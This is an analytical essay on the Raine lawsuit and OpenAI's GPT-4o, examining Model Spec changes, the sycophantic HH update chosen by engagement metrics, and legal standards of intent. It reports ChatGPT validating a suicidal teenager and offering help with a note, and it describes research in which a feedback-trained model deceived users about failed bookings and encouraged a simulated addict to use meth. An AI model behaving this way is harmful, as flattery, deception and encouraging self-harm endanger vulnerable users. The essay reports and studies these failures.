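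The Raines' lawyers allege that ChatGPT used stored facts to personalise its replies but assumed that each new request was innocent, whatever Adam had written before. If so, it could recall his philosophical beliefs but did not act on months of suicidal messages. That would be consistent with OpenAI putting engagement ahead of safety, but also with it building memory for convenience and never thinking of it as a safety tool.

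The lawyers cite phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you" as human-like mannerisms, and argue that they blur the difference between software and real care, especially for teenagers. The innocent explanation is that conversation is awkward without the word "I", and that a cold reply could hurt someone who is already frightened. But OpenAI chose the warm tone, and its February 2025 rules included sample wording such as "I'm really sorry to hear that you've been feeling this way". Under both those rules and the 2024 version, the model was not supposed to pretend to know what a user was going through. ChatGPT's claim to know Adam better than his brother did is hard to reconcile with that instruction.

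On sycophancy, the lawyers can cite OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was explaining an April 2025 update, which it released two weeks after Adam died and later rolled back. It also wrote that it "did not fully account for" how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which describes an oversight rather than a plan. A developer can want a model to be encouraging, as a teacher might be with a nervous student, without wanting it to validate despair.

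ChatGPT also repeatedly offered to keep talking to Adam. The lawyers attribute this to "design choices that prioritized session length over user safety". They cite the growth in his use, which eventually passed 650 messages a day, counting both sides of the conversation. His use could have grown because the design hooks people, or because he was getting worse and had found somewhere to talk about it. A friend or a crisis-line volunteer might also say "I'm here if you want to talk more". Chai's developers stated that they selected replies for engagement, and the lawyers would need similar evidence from inside OpenAI to prove their claim about session length.

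Constant availability is the weakest evidence of purpose, because nearly all software and many crisis lines are available at 3 a.m. But OpenAI's system had recorded Adam's age as 16, and the company could have set limits, such as interrupting his sessions. According to the lawyers, he averaged 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, and his sessions often ran past 2 a.m.

More broadly, the lawyers argue that the features work together. Memory makes praise more personal, a human voice makes it more believable, and ChatGPT is available more often than any friend. This is a plausible explanation of how someone could become dependent, but a company can add features one at a time, each for its own reason, and end up with a combination that nobody planned. In a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), other plaintiffs' lawyers list the same five features in almost the same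 words. This shows that the legal teams agree on the theory, but it adds no evidence for it.

The story of GPT-4o's launch is better evidence, but it seems to show recklessness more than a careful plan to make people dependent. The lawyers allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the launch to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google event by one day. They say that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. One employee later said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. The team that later called the testing "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks, so its remarks do not establish that anyone had warned Altman about users like Adam.

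### How OpenAI changed its rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. Altman has said that it lets people see "how we intend for the model to behave". This makes it unusually direct evidence of what people at OpenAI wanted, or at least of what they were willing to publish. It is weaker evidence of what ChatGPT did, because models trained to follow the rules can still break them.

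The table compares the rules, as the complaint reproduces them, with the lawyers' account of them.

| Date | What the rules asked for | How the family's lawyers describe them |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | ChatGPT had to refuse "any discussion of suicide or self-harm" |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources when applicable, and do not change or quit the conversation | "Engagement became the primary directive" |
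| 12 February 2025 | Be supportive, never change or quit the conversation, suggest further help when appropriate, and avoid normalising harmful behaviour | OpenAI weakened its safety standards again by taking self-harm off the list of disallowed content |

The lawyers read the 2022 rule too broadly. It concerned requests for "inappropriate content", and a boy who writes that he feels no happiness is not requesting content that promotes or depicts self-harm. The rule gave "I can't answer that" as a sample reply, and the passage the lawyers quote doesn't include an instruction to mention a crisis line. But the rule was clear and strict when someone asked about ways to die.

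The May 2024 rule came five days before GPT-4o's launch. Early in the complaint, the lawyers quote its instructions to make users feel "heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. They leave out the instructions in between, to encourage people to seek support and to provide crisis resources, although they quote the full passage later. They acknowledge that OpenAI told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. They also write that the 2024 rules "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that OpenAI had abandoned refusal. The most consistent reading is that OpenAI still wanted ChatGPT to refuse to help with self-harm but to keep talking to the person.

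According to the lawyers, the 2024 rules also required ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and barred it from asking users to clarify what they intended. This instruction is harder to defend, because someone worried about a friend would ask what the friend intended.

The lawyers accuse OpenAI of removing self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. But Ostrovsky (2025), in the TIME article *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, writes that OpenAI introduced the list in the February version and left self-harm off it. In either case, OpenAI decided not to group self-harm with subjects such as weapons instructions and copyrighted material. It put self-harm in a section on taking "extra care in risky situations", which told the model to try to prevent imminent harm.

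In a press summary, *News Alert* (2025), the family's side alleges that OpenAI "downgraded" the ban on encouraging self-harm. But it acknowledges in the complaint that the February rules still contained the ban, as Ostrovsky also reports.

The February text changed in ways that help the family's case. In 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to encourage users to seek support. It softened this to "gently encourage users to consider" doing so, and only "when appropriate". It also made the instruction to stay in the conversation firmer, changing "should not" quit to "should never".

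The lawyers reduce the February rules to three steps: acknowledge emotion, provide reassurance and continue engagement. They argue that ChatGPT followed these steps when it told Adam that he did not owe anyone his survival and offered to help with a suicide note. Their summary omits the instruction to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior", which those replies broke. The replies are therefore poor evidence of what the people who wrote the rules wanted, though they strongly suggest that GPT-4o was unsafe.

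### Keeping people talking or not turning them away

The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI dropped refusals just before launching a model meant to hold people's attention, because refusals interrupted users and shortened their sessions. A more charitable explanation for the instruction never to quit the conversation is that someone who confides that he wants to die and is told "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and not tell anyone else. Crisis-line volunteers likewise do not hang up on callers for mentioning suicide.

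Most of the text supports the charitable explanation. A company interested only in session length would have no reason to send users elsewhere for help, or to warn its model against unrealistic reassurance. But OpenAI wrote the rules for the public, so it would probably have left out a commercial motive even if it had one. The two motives can also coexist. The staff who drafted the rule may have cared about people in distress, while executives welcomed it because it suited a product that people return to.

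The timing is weak evidence of intent. A company might add a rule just before a launch to increase engagement, but it might also routinely update its rules when it releases a new model.

The lawyers' comparison with copyright is harder for OpenAI to answer. ChatGPT refuses to reproduce song lyrics or the full text of a book, so OpenAI knew how to make it refuse. Concern for people in distress explains why OpenAI would want ChatGPT to be willing to talk about despair, but not why it gave Adam information about ways to die, since it could have withheld that and stayed in the conversation.

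Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told Ostrovsky that the rules were contradictory because they required ChatGPT to keep the conversation going without enabling self-harm. The two instructions are compatible, and a good counsellor follows both. But a model may learn to follow one more reliably than the other, particularly in long conversations, and a careful developer would check for this.

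OpenAI's later tests suggest that this was a problem. The lawyers cite an August 2025 document about GPT-5 that includes results for GPT-4o. In a category covering self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers asked single questions but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. If they are right, OpenAI hadn't properly tested how the model behaved in these conversations when it told the model never to quit them.

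The family also relies on what happened to Adam after the February change. According to *News Alert*, he had a few dozen chats a day in January 2025, and 1.6% of them contained self-harm language. In April he had 300 a day, and 17% did. If "a few dozen" means 36, the number of chats with self-harm language rose from fewer than one a day to about 50.

The new rule may have contributed to this rise, but the figures cannot prove it. According to the complaint, ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with Adam by January, so the February rule did not start those discussions. His worsening condition could have led him both to use ChatGPT more and to talk more about self-harm. ChatGPT's behavior also may not have changed on the day OpenAI published the rule. OpenAI could investigate the rule's effect by comparing many similar users before and after the model changed.

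Klenk's test would be whether OpenAI would have kept the instruction to stay in the conversation if it had learned that this did not help people in distress. OpenAI did not bring back the 2022 rule after the Raines sued, which their lawyers find revealing, but a company that sincerely thought refusal was dangerous would not have brought it back either.

### From reckless indifference to intentional misconduct

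The family originally argued that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market without adequate testing. When their lawyers added the rule changes to the case in October 2025, they said their theory had moved from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". Ostrovsky reports that this could increase the damages, and that the lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks ChatGPT posed and disregarded them. Proving this would show conscious disregard rather than purpose, which is very close to the recklessness the lawyers said they had moved beyond.

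The word "intentional" is ambiguous here. OpenAI certainly changed its rules intentionally, and it may have done so to increase engagement, as Edelson alleges. But neither would mean that it intended users to become dependent, let alone to die. It may well still be to blame if the changes led to harm.

In the complaint, the Raines' lawyers allege three different mental states. They accuse OpenAI of designing features to create dependency, which would mean it acted with purpose. They allege that executives "knew" these features would endanger minors without safeguards, which would count as knowledge if the executives were practically certain of the harm. They also call Altman's approach a "reckless strategy", which would mean he consciously disregarded a risk.

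The most useful evidence on conscious disregard is a post OpenAI published on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines first sued. OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations, but it did not say when it learned this. The lawyers suggest it found out during testing before the launch or in the months afterwards. The case for conscious disregard is strong if staff knew while Adam was still using ChatGPT and did little about it. But if they found out that summer, the post is no evidence that they ignored the danger to him.

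Other evidence of early knowledge is weaker. The lawyers allege, on information and belief, that internal data from after May 2024 showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental-health crises. Among the red flags from before February 2025, *News Alert* also lists Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. But he gave it in an interview after the Raines sued, so it does not show what he knew while Adam was alive.

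The Raines could win without proving any of this. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* lists the original claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, and all three remain in the amended complaint. Strict product liability depends on whether a product was defective, not on what its makers intended. Evidence of intent would matter more for the size of the award, including any punitive damages.

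### OpenAI's defence

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and argued that his misuse of the chatbot had contributed to any harm. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It accused him of breaking its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid anyone to bypass its safeguards.

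This argument is mainly about causes, but the referrals are also evidence about intent. A company that wanted to cut users off from other help would be unlikely to build a chatbot that recommended it so often. Still, the referrals do not excuse the other replies. OpenAI described this kind of failure in its August post, in which ChatGPT first points someone to a suicide hotline and then, after many messages, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

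According to the complaint, Adam told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports part of OpenAI's account. But people with such a history are among those the safeguards are meant to protect. The argument about parental permission is weaker if ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16, because OpenAI's software then held the fact that should have prompted more care.

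OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the court agrees, the families could lose their strict product liability claims and would have to rely more on negligence. Their case would then depend more on what OpenAI's staff knew about the risks.

In a different case over a mass shooting in Florida, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the user was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make about Adam, who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he intended to kill himself.

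### The coordinated cases

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court grouped the Raines' suit with 11 others as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431. OpenAI supported the grouping, but the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. Murphy paused all 12 cases and barred new motions about evidence until a judge took over the group. A federal judge has allowed a related suit over a murder-suicide to run alongside the state proceedings, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

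The other cases may help to test the claim about dependency. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that five of the eight cases in the original petition concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. The Raines' lawyers argue that GPT-4o's design was particularly dangerous for teenagers because their brains are still developing, but this cannot explain the death of a 48-year-old man. If the adults' and teenagers' records show the same pattern, the design becomes a more likely cause, though the records would still not establish why OpenAI chose it.

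By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal. One of the newest comes from Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, also appears in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents Habib, announced his suit and two others in October. Eight states filed their own suits that month, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

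Tech Justice Law accuses OpenAI of designing its models to keep users talking by manipulating their emotions. The claims across its three suits include deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, which is much harder to attribute to carelessness than a product defect is. Mathias died in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so the company cannot claim it was unaware of the problem. It could still argue that it had improved those safeguards, or that they did not fail as his father alleges.

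There appears to be no trial date yet, no ruling on whether OpenAI is liable and no public release of its internal documents. Ostrovsky reports that during discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, OpenAI asked for a full list of the people who attended Adam's memorial. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to go through terabytes of data and to question OpenAI's staff under oath. Drafts of the Model Spec could show who added the words "never change or quit the conversation", what reasons they gave, and whether anyone objected. Records of what staff measured after the change would be just as useful. If staff tracked how long distressed users stayed but not whether those users got help, the family's account of OpenAI's motives would become much more convincing.

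## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: choosing a model by return visits

The Raines still lack the internal records that would show why OpenAI's staff made their choices. Journalists have learned more about the company's decision to release an update to GPT-4o two weeks after Adam's death. The update flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs. OpenAI gave its own explanation a week after the release, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

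### How HH won

Nick Turley, who oversaw the update and became head of ChatGPT in 2025, joined OpenAI from consumer software in 2022. In early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley recalled that this was controversial because researchers did not see why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025 the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

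Engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each using a slightly different method to improve its science, its coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They then ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

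Experienced staff then gave HH what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which they talk to a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It pushed too hard to keep conversations going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI released HH to everyone anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users began mocking it almost immediately. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring GG, a version from late March.

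### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI trains GPT-4o on several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

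Users' approval therefore affected the outcome twice. Their ratings shaped the candidate models, and their preferences and return visits then helped the company choose among them. HH could have learned from the ratings to flatter people without learning anything about whether they came back. In that case, return visits would have affected only the company's choice between models, which is the outer loop that Carroll and colleagues describe.

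Training on user approval was also less new than OpenAI's explanation might suggest. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) trace GPT-4o's sycophancy to an internal shift towards user feedback. Low (2025) reposted a longer text of the article as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, in which people who trained the model describe a method called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and the engineers trained GPT-4o on the users' choices.

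Before GPT-4o launched in 2024, versions trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. But people loved an anonymous version on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. The engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

OpenAI may also have instructed the model in writing to mirror its users. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted HH's standing instructions, which included "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking" and "adapt to the user's tone and preference". If the text is genuine, somebody at OpenAI wanted this mirroring. Matching a user's tone doesn't require praising a bad business plan, and a good teacher also adapts her tone to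 a student. But someone who tells a model to adapt to the user's preference ought to consider what it will do when the user prefers flattery.

### Where the two accounts differ

| Question | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What did the A/B tests find? | Users preferred HH and returned to it daily more often | Users who tried it seemed to like it; such tests cover ratings, preferences and "usage patterns" |
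| What did the testers report? | HH was too eager to continue conversations and to validate users | The model felt "slightly off", and some testers worried about its tone and style |
| Did anyone mention sycophancy? | Yes, the tone team set up a Slack channel to discuss it | Staff had discussed the risk for a while, but did not explicitly flag it in hands-on testing |
| Why did the release go ahead? | Performance metrics won out over the vibe check | Positive signals from users outweighed testers' subjective doubts |
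| What replaced HH? | GG, which was also sycophantic | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" |

Both accounts agree that the numbers looked good, that some experienced staff had doubts, and that the company trusted the numbers, a decision OpenAI called "the wrong call". They disagree mainly about what the staff warned of. "Slightly off" could describe a minor fault of style, such as too many exclamation marks, while a warning that the model was flattering people and prolonging conversations would have identified the actual problem.

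Both accounts might be accurate. The team could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it in the formal test results, and a manager who saw only those results could have missed it. But a company could also choose the words "wasn't explicitly flagged" carefully to describe a problem that many employees were discussing. The dated Slack messages and a list of who read them would settle which explanation is right.

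OpenAI doesn't mention return visits in its explanation, although "usage patterns" would naturally include them. The four employees' account is more specific and more damaging. A thumbs-up at least expresses an opinion of a reply, whereas a measure of daily returns counts a user as a success even if they come back every day because the chatbot is feeding a delusion.

### What OpenAI intended, from the first tests to the withdrawal

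There is little sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted flattery before the A/B tests. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had aimed for a personality that felt "more intuitive and effective". The company had an obvious reason to say so afterwards, but its Model Spec had already ruled out sycophancy before the release. Fortune reported that OpenAI had told the model in that document that it exists "to help the user, not flatter them". A critic of the update accused OpenAI of losing control of its product rather than of manipulating people, telling Fortune that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

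The company did want more users to return. On Klenk's definition, that could be enough for manipulation if the staff did not care whether users had good reasons to return. But every finalist had to pass tests of intelligence, which suggests that the staff cared at least in part.

Before the vibe check, a manager looking at HH's results could honestly think that people were returning because it was better at maths. Afterwards, anyone who had heard the tone team's complaint could not claim to be unaware of a second possible explanation, that HH brought people back by flattering them. A cautious manager would have checked which explanation was right before releasing HH, for example by reading conversations from the users who returned most often. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so HH's good scores did not show whether the tone team was right.

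Whether the release amounted to conscious disregard depends on which risks the decision-makers saw. If they thought sycophancy was just irritating, they ignored only a risk of annoying people. The danger to vulnerable users would have been harder to see from a chart, but there were signs of it. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them better than anyone ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages and asked colleagues to look into them.

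The same month, OpenAI's safety researchers and their partners at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study could not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more. But it was a reason not to treat every extra visit as a good sign. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea "fell by the wayside" for months.

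Nobody has shown that one person had seen the emails, the study and the tone team's complaint by 25 April and then approved HH. These signs are easy to connect in hindsight. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations, and were not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. The self-harm scores alleged in the Raine case don't contradict this, because software produced them automatically.

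There is even less evidence of purpose. Someone at OpenAI would have had to think that HH's flattery was bringing people back and want it for that reason, and no employee has described a conversation in which anyone said this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company "inadvertently" destabilised some users' minds. The word describes the harm, so somebody could still have welcomed the flattery, but their report doesn't support the claim that OpenAI planned to hurt people.

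Later retellings go further than the original investigation. The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, states that management approved HH "to prioritize engagement metrics". The original says that the metrics won, which could also mean that managers trusted them as a measure of quality. PPC Land, reporting on Florida's lawsuit of June 2026, calls sycophancy "a designed feature" of GPT-4o. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states that sued in October also present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and build dependency. The states may be right, but HH is an awkward example for them because sycophancy went against OpenAI's published design for the model.

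HH fits Pepp and colleagues' definition much better. After the release, OpenAI's teams examined HH and concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. If users also preferred HH in the A/B tests because it flattered them, its flattery could be manipulative for the same reason as the invented version B's. HH may still have won partly on its merits, and testing it against a version with the same abilities but a plainer tone could show how much the flattery mattered.

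The withdrawal is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. Over a weekend, the company gave up HH, a version that its own tests had shown would bring more people back. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI had wanted HH to behave this way, even though the company may also have had a commercial motive, because it was being widely mocked by then and a ridiculously flattering chatbot is bad for business.

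OpenAI's choice of replacement, GG, is more troubling. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. On that account, the flattery was a known side effect of keeping a more capable model rather than a purpose, because flattering people does nothing to preserve a model's ability in maths. The word "annoying" also suggests that Altman had not yet connected the flattery with serious harm.

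HH lasted less than a week, while GG and its successors in the GPT-4o line remained the default until August. GG, released in late March, would have been the default in the last days of Adam Raine's life. The months after OpenAI withdrew HH matter more than the weekend before in establishing what the company knowingly exposed its users to.

### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen it

A researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models by 2021, and Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022. People inside OpenAI had worried about attachment even earlier. In 2020, when Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide. It sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some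 of the harm "was foreseen".

The closest experimental warning appeared in November 2024, five months before HH. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) began with a small open model that had ordinary safety training. The model wrote replies, and another model played the user and gave each one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each round of training made the approved replies more likely. Within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs, and telling others that it had booked their tickets when the booking had failed.

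In another trial, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from hints in their background, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sensible advice. In one conversation, it told a recovering addict called Pedro to take a small hit of methamphetamine to get through the week. This model scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy than it had before training. Adding safety examples did little to stop the behaviour, and filtering out bad conversations sometimes produced subtler steering, such as talking users out of a booking that the chatbot could not make.

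No real people took part, and the researchers decided how the gullible users would respond. Williams and colleagues therefore showed what training on thumbs-ups can produce, but not how often real users would reward it. The cause of sycophancy is also less certain, since Yang and colleagues (2026) later found that most of the sycophancy in their three open models was already present before preference training began.

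The Washington Post's *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025) links the experiments directly to the GPT-4o update, which used versions of the methods tested in them. Micah Carroll, one of the two lead researchers, told the newspaper that he had not expected the practice to become common at major laboratories so soon "because of the clear risks". If a specialist thought the risks were clear enough to deter companies, it is hard to argue that OpenAI could not have foreseen them.

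HH's fault was also much easier to find than the one in the experiments. It flattered people so openly that they posted screenshots as jokes, and even a simple sycophancy test would probably have caught it. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to add such tests. They should stop another HH, but a model that flatters only the most suggestible 2% of users could pass them. Average results from an A/B test would be little help either, because misleading two users may barely change the average if the other 98 are contented.

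That makes a strong case for negligence. Conscious disregard is harder to show, because the person who approves a release may not have thought of a risk that is well known in the field. The staff warnings about user feedback reported by Schechner and colleagues come closest to showing it, if they reached Turley or whoever else approved HH. The article's sources are anonymous, and it doesn't say when the warnings were given or to whom. More evidence may emerge, because 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

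### What OpenAI did once it knew

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI could no longer claim not to know what users' ratings might do to a model. It promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Whether that discourages flattery depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Asking people a month later whether the advice was good would count against flattery, while counting how many still use ChatGPT might reward it.

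OpenAI set out its aims for ChatGPT more fully on 4 August 2025. "Our goal isn't to hold your attention," it wrote, adding that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also introduced the break reminders that its researchers had suggested months earlier. But OpenAI was still tracking return visits, the measure on which HH had done well, so a promise not to try to increase time spent would not have prevented the release.

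GPT-5, which OpenAI released later that month, was less effusive and pushed back more against delusions. Outside experts found it safer, although it could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI made the change knowing that many users enjoyed the old warmth, which suggests that keeping people attached was not its only priority. It also tried to retire GPT-4o immediately, but when paying customers protested, it restored the model for them within days.

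Customers had asked for the old model, some for serious reasons. A Wall Street Journal article licensed to To Vima describes a man who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide. In October, Altman said the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. He therefore knew about the harm by then. Selling people a product they asked for is not manipulation in itself, but their requests are weaker evidence of consent if the product's flattery caused their attachment to it.

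By then, OpenAI also had figures from a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release. They suggested that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15%, or 1.2 million people on the same base, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

In the same month Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A growth target is not a plan to flatter people, and there are many innocent ways to meet one, such as making the product faster. But Turley had apparently identified lack of connection as part of the problem, and OpenAI was giving customers a choice of friendlier personalities.

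In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. In his memo, he asked for "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that the increase in daily use from these signals was more than statistically significant, calling it "a 'wow' bump". Turley said publicly that ChatGPT should keep growing and feel "even more intuitive and personal", according to Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025). OpenAI was under real pressure, since ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

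The December memo is better evidence about intent than the April release. In April, OpenAI could say it had misjudged what the ratings would do, but when it asked for more of those ratings in December, it had already seen both the extra use and the flattery. Altman reportedly believed the company had dealt with the worst effects, and a spokeswoman said it balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing so that ChatGPT could be warm without being overly agreeable. If those checks worked and staff could stop a release, OpenAI was taking a known risk with precautions. If another good A/B result could still override them, OpenAI was closer to conscious disregard than it had been with HH.

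OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer versions now offered the warmth people had missed. It didn't mention harm. But To Vima, citing people briefed on the decision, reports that officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping the model partly because they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain.

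If those people are right, OpenAI gave the public the less embarrassing of its reasons. OpenAI said some business and education customers kept access until 3 April. Meanwhile, some of the model's admirers were rebuilding their companion with the version that OpenAI still sold to software developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

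## What regulators and courts must prove about intent

A court would not need to decide why OpenAI released, kept or retired GPT-4o to hold the company responsible for harm the model caused. How much a plaintiff must prove about a company's state of mind depends on what the plaintiff wants. An injured user can usually win compensation, and a regulator can often get a harmful practice stopped, without proving intent. Extra penalties and punitive damages are harder to win, but they rarely require proof that anyone set out to manipulate people.

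### Liability without intent

The private suits against OpenAI rely mainly on strict product liability and negligence. The plaintiff in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, makes seven claims, all for strict liability, negligence or unfair business practices. He could win all of them without proving that OpenAI meant to manipulate him.

Under strict liability in California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger, but only if the danger was known or knowable from the science of the time. In November 2024, Williams and colleagues published their experiments on training chatbots for users' approval. A plaintiff could argue that the danger was knowable from then on, whether or not anyone at OpenAI had read them.

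Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A jury could decide that a careful company would have tested HH for sycophancy after its own tone team complained, even if everyone who approved the release honestly thought HH was the better model. A Los Angeles jury applied this standard to Meta and YouTube and found them liable for negligently designing addictive platforms, according to the Platformer article *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

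A verdict like that against OpenAI would establish that ChatGPT was unsafe or that OpenAI took too little care over safety. It would not establish that the company is a manipulator on Noggle's definition, or even on Klenk's, because a company can be careless about safety and still care whether its users have good reasons to come back.

### Deceptive, unfair and wilful

State attorneys general mostly sue under consumer protection law, which prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. The usual tests for deception and unfairness do not depend on what the company intended. A practice is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI also uses a common test of unfairness, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot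 reasonably avoid and that outweighs the product's benefits.

A company's state of mind matters more when a state seeks penalties. Kentucky is seeking $2,000 from Character Technologies for each wilful violation. If a court counted one violation for each of a hypothetical 100,000 misled users, the penalties would total $200 million. Kentucky could collect that amount only by proving that the violations were wilful.

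In some states, a company can commit a "wilful" violation without intending to. Florida and Arizona treat a violation as wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was of the prohibited kind, so negligence is enough. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land reports, so a company could owe a very large penalty for wilful violations over a danger that nobody there had thought about.

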